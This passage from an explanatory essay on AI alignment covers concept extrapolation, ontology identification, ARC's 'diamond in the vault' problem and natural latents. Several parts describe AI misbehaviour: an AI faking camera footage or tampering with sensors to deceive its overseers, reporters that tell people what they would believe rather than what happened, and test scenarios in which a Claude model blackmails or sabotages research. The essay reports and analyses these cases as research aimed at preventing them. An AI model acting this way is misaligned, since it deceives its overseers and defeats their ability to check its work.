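|---|---|---|---|
| Pester people until they click "happy" | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Tell jokes and ignore the survey | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Do some of both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The gap is (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) − 0.7 = 0.3. If one policy scored 1 on both, the gap would be zero and the ambiguity would be harmless.

When the gap is large, the AI should become more cautious or ask people for more information. But an AI that can predict the answer to every question might find that different honest questions lead to different rewards, so it would in effect choose its own goal by choosing what to ask. Armstrong would train the AI to recognise manipulative questions. He accepts, though, that a sufficiently capable AI would eventually have nothing left to learn from people and would have to complete the definition by its own judgement.

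### Concept extrapolation and its difficulties

Armstrong later called the remedy concept extrapolation. His collection of posts *Concept Extrapolation* defines it as the skill of safely extending a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training situation to a more general one. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he placed every case on one continuum, from recognising a car after someone repaints it to coping with a change in the AI's ontology. Some concepts can be extended in more than one way. The everyday idea of heat, for example, led both to the physicist's definition of temperature and to the study of how warmth feels. He counts the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extrapolation, although it went well beyond what the phrase's writers intended.

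The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the world always has new features. The Bitcoin blockchain, for example, gets longer almost every day. Someone who has always wanted a high bank balance might want it high forever, or high until the blockchain reaches a certain length and low afterwards. The person's past behaviour fits both preferences, and once the blockchain reaches that length, no compromise between them is possible. Armstrong answered that an AI should ignore a reversal unless the person's preferences or behaviour gave some sign of it. He admitted that cautious mixtures don't work for directly opposed values, and called them a placeholder for a fuller method. His answer is reasonable for bank balances, but it relies on the AI knowing which changes people would consider relevant.

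The order in which an AI encounters new things may also affect how it extends a concept. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* starts with someone who has only seen small black dogs. If they next meet wolves and Saint Bernards, they might extend "dog" to cover both, and later settle on a category that includes all dogs and wolves. If they instead met every kind of dog and other animal at once, they would arrive at the usual category of dogs. A commenter found the general point plausible but this example unconvincing.

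The same essay distinguishes a concept from a rule that happens to pick out its members. "Small and black" would identify every dog in the first environment, but in a wider one it would include black rocks and exclude white poodles. Neural networks tend to learn and extend the rule, even though their designers wanted them to extend the concept.

Armstrong also told AXRP that concept extrapolation might solve part of the symbol grounding problem. Suppose an AI learns its goal from videos of happy people. The best-fitting explanation is that the goal is to produce such videos, and an AI acting on it might fill the universe with them. Armstrong said he strongly believed, but had not proved, that for an AI with a good world-model, the happiness of real people would be one of the next simplest explanations, far simpler than one based on the movements of Jupiter's moons. If so, designers could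 rule out the first explanation and be left with roughly what they wanted.

### Aligned AI's experiments

Armstrong co-founded the company Aligned AI to turn these ideas into working methods, and it began with images. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a set of pictures of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written on it and every other face has "SAD", so the labels could refer to the expression or to the word. The algorithm also receives unlabelled pictures, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". It must produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, and a person can then say which was intended.

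The task is harder when few pictures have conflicting features. An existing method, DivDis, trains several classifiers and penalises mutual information between their answers on the unlabelled pictures. It works best when about half the pictures conflict, because expression and word are then independent. When only 10% conflict, and expressions and words are each evenly split, knowing the word gives 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits about the expression. DivDis would therefore heavily penalise two classifiers that correctly identified the expression and the word respectively.

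Aligned AI's method scored 0.925 with 10% of pictures in conflict and averaged 0.903 over the range from 0% to 30%. Mostly random behaviour can reach 0.75. A commenter thought the task was about clustering, because an algorithm could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups and use the labelled ones to work out which was which. The company replied that it meant the benchmark as a simple model of detecting, after deployment, that features that used to occur together no longer do.

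On AXRP, Armstrong discussed pictures of one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People decided in advance that the two important features were the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve in every digit could also be used to classify the pictures. Which features are worth separating depends on the unlabelled data. If it contains many pictures of a zero above a one, that is a reason for the algorithm to separate top from bottom. The AI can therefore use the web of connotations in practice, by keeping together the features that stay together in its experience. But it may not notice an ambiguity until it has seen, or at least imagined, a case that reveals it.

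In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman tried the approach on photographs of tanks taken on bright days and forests taken on dark ones. An ordinary classifier learned to tell the photographs apart by brightness, while theirs also found a second hypothesis that separated tanks from forests in new pictures. They published sample images without accuracy figures, so it is hard to know how reliable the second hypothesis was.

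The company then moved from pictures to agents. CoinRun is a simple platform game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. Their agent, ACE, also explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. It compared what it saw there with its training data and produced two candidate goals, going right and getting the coin. One version of ACE pursued the average of the two goals. For the other version, a person looked at one picture for each goal and chose the coin. The agent then practised for 100,000 steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the reward.

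| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: moves and jumps right at random | 55.50% | – |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the best result as a more than four-fold improvement, which refers to the margin over the baseline. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Part of the gain could come from practice on the new levels, which the standard agent never had. But practice alone is unlikely to explain why ACE turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

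The algorithm is proprietary, so others can't easily check or extend the result. Armstrong told Fortune (2023) that the agent made good progress with half as many examples, and that the company wanted it to need none. Even in the best version, a person still made the key decision by choosing a picture. This took one click for coins, but for "positive experience" a person might not know which picture to choose.

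### Which features trained systems follow

Recent experiments with simple agents show that training history affects which of two features an agent follows when features that occurred together in training no longer do. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze, and then offered them pairs of objects they hadn't been trained to choose between. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single ranking of the objects correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often for about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the ranking.

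Agents usually followed shape rather than colour, although both had identified the training goal equally well. Agents trained on a second object kept some preference for features of the first, and reversing the order of training could change their final preferences considerably. This resembles the worry about dogs and wolves, except that here the designers changed the goal between stages. The results also suggest that the feature an agent follows depends on its architecture and history, which may have little to do with its designers' web of connotations.

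With language models, developers can explain a concept as well as give examples of it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The test scenarios gave the model a goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmail or sabotaging research, and it misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

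A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, did as well as the largest of these. Training on this smaller set also carried over better to a broader audit of the model's behaviour. The most important step in preparing the advice was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants the model to have. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

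Kutasov and colleagues also hoped that if a model had a detailed picture of Claude's character, training it on a few of Claude's traits would lead it to show the rest. This is close to Armstrong's idea that kindness and truthfulness come along with "good". The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments measured the model's behavior, and a model could behave better without having a concept of "good" that extends the way a person's would. The rewriting may also have improved the answers in ways unrelated to the reasons they gave.

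Some of the benefit of giving reasons may come from something other than their content, which is another reason for caution. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model to put its answers to mathematics questions in a box. The model then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. This rose to 94.5% when each training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer. But it also rose to 62.5% when the sentence merely described the question as part of a larger set of problems, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

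## Ontology identification: finding a human concept inside the AI's own model

An AI could work out what a person means by "happiness" and still have no way to plan for it, because it plans in terms of its own world-model. The reader who noticed this gap in the agenda called it a second symbol grounding problem, this time for the AI. In a simple game, training more or less solves it. An agent that learns to win develops internal variables suited to what it can see and do, although people who look inside can't interpret them. The reader also asked whether a general solution would make much of the agenda unnecessary. If researchers could ground both the person's symbols and the AI's, they might be able to find whatever corresponds to "human values" in the AI's internal language and tell it to pursue that, without collecting partial preferences.

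Armstrong's own plan depends on something similar. When asked how he would tell an AI to optimise for whatever an idealised version of his procedure would produce, he answered that he would give it a grounding, a definition of what people want, and some valid ways of approximating it. So even the instruction to follow the procedure has to refer to something in the AI's model.

### Ontological crises

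Soares and Fallenstein (2014), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI alignment, defined ontology identification in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* as the problem of taking goals stated in one ontology and finding that ontology in a given world-model. Their example is an AI that people score by how much diamond the world contains after it acts. This goal is about as simple as a goal can be, since diamond has a definite atomic structure. But the AI's world-model might be an arbitrary computer program that predicts observations well and has no variable labelled "atom". Someone would have to find what represents atoms in the program before they could measure the amount of diamond. Finding atoms would be harder still if the program modelled quantum physics, and finding "money" or "flourishing humans" would be harder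 than finding diamonds.

An AI can also run into this problem after its designers have set its goal successfully. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its goal no longer has a definite meaning. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. Defining the goal by the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the crisis, because those stay the same when the model changes, but he rejected this because designers care about the region itself and an agent might manipulate the inputs instead.

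He tested another method on a very small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program looked for a translation between the two models that let each one predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. The best result from ten runs was:

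| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent therefore still aims for the right-hand end, as most people would expect. This result favours the view that structure alone can guide a translation, but this goal was easy because the agent can detect when it has reached the end. If its goal had been the old place 3, the same translation would give the new place 4 full value and the middle place about half, and it is unclear whether the designers would want that. In other cases the translation is less ambiguous. Armstrong told AXRP that an old concept sometimes has only one real successor, and he saw no real choice about how to rebuild Newton's concepts for relativity.

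### The pointers problem

Both of these examples start from a goal that someone has already written down. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, considered goals that exist only in people's heads. People mostly value things like trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are latent variables in their world-models, meaning that people infer them without observing them directly. People also want these things to be real. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures show mass graves, but doesn't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI might conclude that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

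The obvious correction is to make the AI serve what the person values instead of the person's estimate of it, but what the person values may not exist in the AI's model. If the person values the happiness of ghosts, for example, an AI with an accurate world-model has nothing to improve, because that model contains no ghosts. If the AI uses the person's model instead, it will make bad predictions. Wentworth expects that many concepts, unlike "ghost", will have counterparts in the AI's model. Trees follow a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different world-model could recognise the pattern.

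A critic suggested that people could find the right variables in an AI by describing their concepts in English. Wentworth replied that this shows only that the variables exist. People also need to know which ones they are, or be able to point to them some other way, before they can reward the AI for the right thing.

The critic then imagined a conversation with an alien who comes to understand human happiness perfectly and still doesn't care about it. This seems very different from the problem with ghosts. What counts as a pointer depends on the alien. An obedient alien needs only an English phrase, one that learns from rewards needs labelled examples, and another might need surgery on a particular group of neurons. Wentworth thought all three involved the same task of specifying what people want and nothing else. But the critic was right to separate the difficulties, because better interpretability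 tools might locate "happiness" inside an AI but couldn't find a referent for "ghost".

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) put the problem in a form that researchers could try to solve. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The AI must have represented the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted the footage. So the developers add a reporter, a component that uses the AI's internal activity to answer questions,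 and train it on cases where people know the answer.

Training could produce what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which converts the AI's own picture of events into human terms. It could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the footage. Asked whether the diamond is still there, they would answer as follows:

| What happened | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
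|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief took it and faked the footage perfectly | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters make the same number of errors in training, so their training scores can't distinguish them. If people mislabelled a few cases, the human simulator would score better, because it would reproduce those mistakes.

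More varied data helps only up to a point. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. If the operator used one of a hundred software flaws, an observer might check for three others and notice nothing, so a simulation of that observer would get the answer wrong. A simulation of someone who checked for all hundred flaws would get it right, and would fail only later, when the AI used an attack based on physics that no human knows. Christiano and colleagues then suppose that AI assistants teach people new science, and finally that people adopt the most predictive world-model anyone can find. That model might have no variables for "diamond" or "robber", in which case people could not label the data at all.

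They reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. Their argument therefore shows that a human simulator is possible, but gives little evidence of how often training would produce one. A later critic added that a reporter with enough freedom to interpret the AI's variables can always find an interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true. Armstrong had the same problem with the waterfall.

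The vault is a serious challenge to Armstrong's claim that two meanings can count as one when nothing in normal experience separates them. Throughout training, "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" are either both true or both false. But an AI that chooses plans by how the footage looks may well find one that makes a person think the diamond is there when it isn't, and the owner cares a great deal about the difference.

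Armstrong has a good reply about the meaning of "diamond". He counts meanings as synonyms only within a set of environments, and ordinary life includes fake jewels and doctored films, where a diamond and the appearance of one differ. He also suggested examining how a person's model connects a symbol with other things. A meteorologist knows what sunlight does to a thermometer even with no sunlit thermometer nearby, and the owner of the vault likewise knows that cameras can mislead. In his 2020 version of the theory, the AI also works out when the person is likely to be wrong, so it would know that the owner's "diamond" refers to the stone, not the picture.

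This describes the correct translation without explaining how to train a reporter to give it. ARC's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals it invited from the public, includes one possible method. Two worlds can produce identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has taken it in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by changing its answers for an irrelevant reason.

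### When two minds must share a concept

If good predictors of the same world arrive at similar concepts, finding a human concept in an AI's model may be much easier than these examples suggest. This is the idea behind Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, high-level concepts that a wide variety of minds would find useful. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of identifying possible meanings before they hear the word. They also cite research showing that neural networks contain a lot of interpretable structure and that different networks develop similar internal representations.

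They then prove when one agent can be sure that another has the information needed to reconstruct its concept. Suppose Alice and Bob both model two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice uses a latent variable a, and Bob uses b. The theorem assumes that:

- they make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂;
- a explains everything that connects X₁ and X₂, so that P(X₁, X₂ | a) = P(X₁ | a) · P(X₂ | a), and the same is true of b.

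Alice can then guarantee that a is a function of b, whatever b Bob happens to use, if and only if she could also work out a from either part alone:

a = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable a natural latent if it explains the connection between two parts and can be recovered from either one. Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, anyone can estimate the temperature very precisely from the detailed state of either of two well-separated portions. Given the temperature, the details of one portion reveal almost nothing more about the other.

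In the proof, Alice can read a from either X₁ or X₂, so a is information the two parts share. Bob's b accounts for everything they share, so it must contain a. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially explains its own connection with X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover that case, so a must be a function of X₁. The same argument applies to X₂.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider someone who flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then flips it another 1,000 times. If every possible bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. It follows that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

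The proof also shows that the theorem guarantees little about Bob's mind. He could track every molecule in one portion of gas without having a separate variable for temperature. The temperature would still be a function of what he tracks, but somebody would have to find that function. Wentworth and Lorell expect minds with limited capacity to prefer the natural latent because it is the smallest variable that suffices. This is reasonable, but they have not proved it.

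Not every concept has a natural latent behind it, either. One reader of this work doubted that "chair" has one, since rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. "Rich" may also lack one if it depends on how someone compares with their neighbours. The diamond does not qualify as a natural latent when the camera footage is the only evidence, because a vault with a diamond and a vault without one can produce identical footage. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee in the situation that worried ARC, though it could still help if Alice and Bob also agreed about other parts of the vault.

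### Whether prediction leads to human concepts

Charlie Steiner, a sympathetic critic, doubted in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* that prediction would lead an AI to human concepts. In his view, human values appear only within a narrow range of abstraction, above biology and below population statistics. An AI scored only on prediction and given ample computing power will be pushed towards lower-level descriptions of the world. Even if it learned from both sensory data and human text, its concepts would eventually generalise differently from ours.

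A commenter replied that different human brains also encode the world differently, yet people manage to learn the values of foreigners. The commenter added that an AI that could express our values in lower-level terms might be just what we want. Steiner answered that "stay healthy" and a detailed description of healthy organs lead to much the same advice today. But with better technology, someone who wanted to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wanted to preserve the organs would refuse.

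Armstrong thought that nothing would push a text predictor from a simplified model of human writing towards physics, while Steiner thought that enough pressure to predict would. The interpretable structure in today's networks suggests that many of their concepts lie between those two levels, roughly where people's own concepts do. This supports Wentworth's optimism about current systems, but Steiner was concerned with systems that have much greater resources.

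These concepts are harder to use than to detect. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) describes tests of methods that break a network's internal activity into separate features. Each feature usually responded to only one known concept, but each concept was spread over many features. When the researchers steered the network by changing one feature at a time, they often affected many concepts, even in idealised conditions. They concluded that correlation isn't enough to show that a feature controls a single concept. The first finding favours the view that familiar concepts are present in networks, while the steering result favours Wentworth's insistence on being able to point to them. The steering result also limits Armstrong's test, because a variable could predict "happiness" very well and still be a poor means of controlling it.

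Some of what a network represents may have no human name. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, an essay from Columbia University, argues that existing human languages cannot adequately describe machine concepts and that people should invent new words for them. If so, human and machine concepts overlap only partially, though the essay also predicts that models will be able to help explain the new words.

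### Having the concept in time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the difficulty influentially in *Superintelligence* (2014). Programming languages have no built-in term for "happiness", so a programmer would have to define it in mathematical operations and memory addresses. Bostrom thought that a superintelligent AI given a faulty definition might fully understand what its programmers had meant, but would still pursue the definition because that was its goal.

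A recent critic argues that language models have changed this, because developers can now train a network that represents "happiness" in detail long before it is powerful, and could use that representation to set a later system's goal. Other readers objected that Bostrom never denied that an AI would understand happiness. The critic replied that Bostrom's scenario makes sense only if that understanding comes too late for developers to use.

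The critic has a strong case on timing. Current models discuss happiness with more nuance than anyone could write into a program by hand, and people can still retrain them. The critic thinks this has changed the problem from practically impossible to "merely tricky", but doesn't think alignment is now automatic, and expects bad results from simply rewarding an AI according to a language model's judgement. Another commenter observed that human brains have always contained a good representation of happiness, and that the obstacle was using it to program something else. The same obstacle applies to a representation inside a network, although researchers can examine and alter a network far more easily than a brain.

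### Whether there is anything to find

Steiner questions whether preferences have a correct translation to find, as the dispute has so far assumed. He points out that humans are clusters of atoms and have preferences only under some simplified model of them as agents. Once someone has chosen the model and a procedure for learning values from it, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. The task is to model people as they want to be modelled. Steiner finds this liberating because nobody has to search for a hidden quantity that doesn't exist.

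Armstrong partly agrees. He said this was one reason he spoke of synthesising, or constructing, a person's utility function rather than learning it. But he still treats partial preferences as facts about a person's mental models, and his procedure starts from them. His position therefore requires more from symbol grounding than Steiner's does, since the AI can be wrong about what "rich" refers to in a person's wish to be rich, even if there is no single correct way to combine that wish with the person's others.

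The same disagreement arises in the ghost example. A commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that researchers shouldn't impose a general rule for matching one model to another, because the right match depends on the person's preferences. Someone who cares about ghosts and learns that there are none might stop caring, or might care about the memory of the dead instead. Comparing world-models couldn't settle which of these the AI should assume. The diamond example is different because the owner already knows that a picture of the diamond is no substitute for it.
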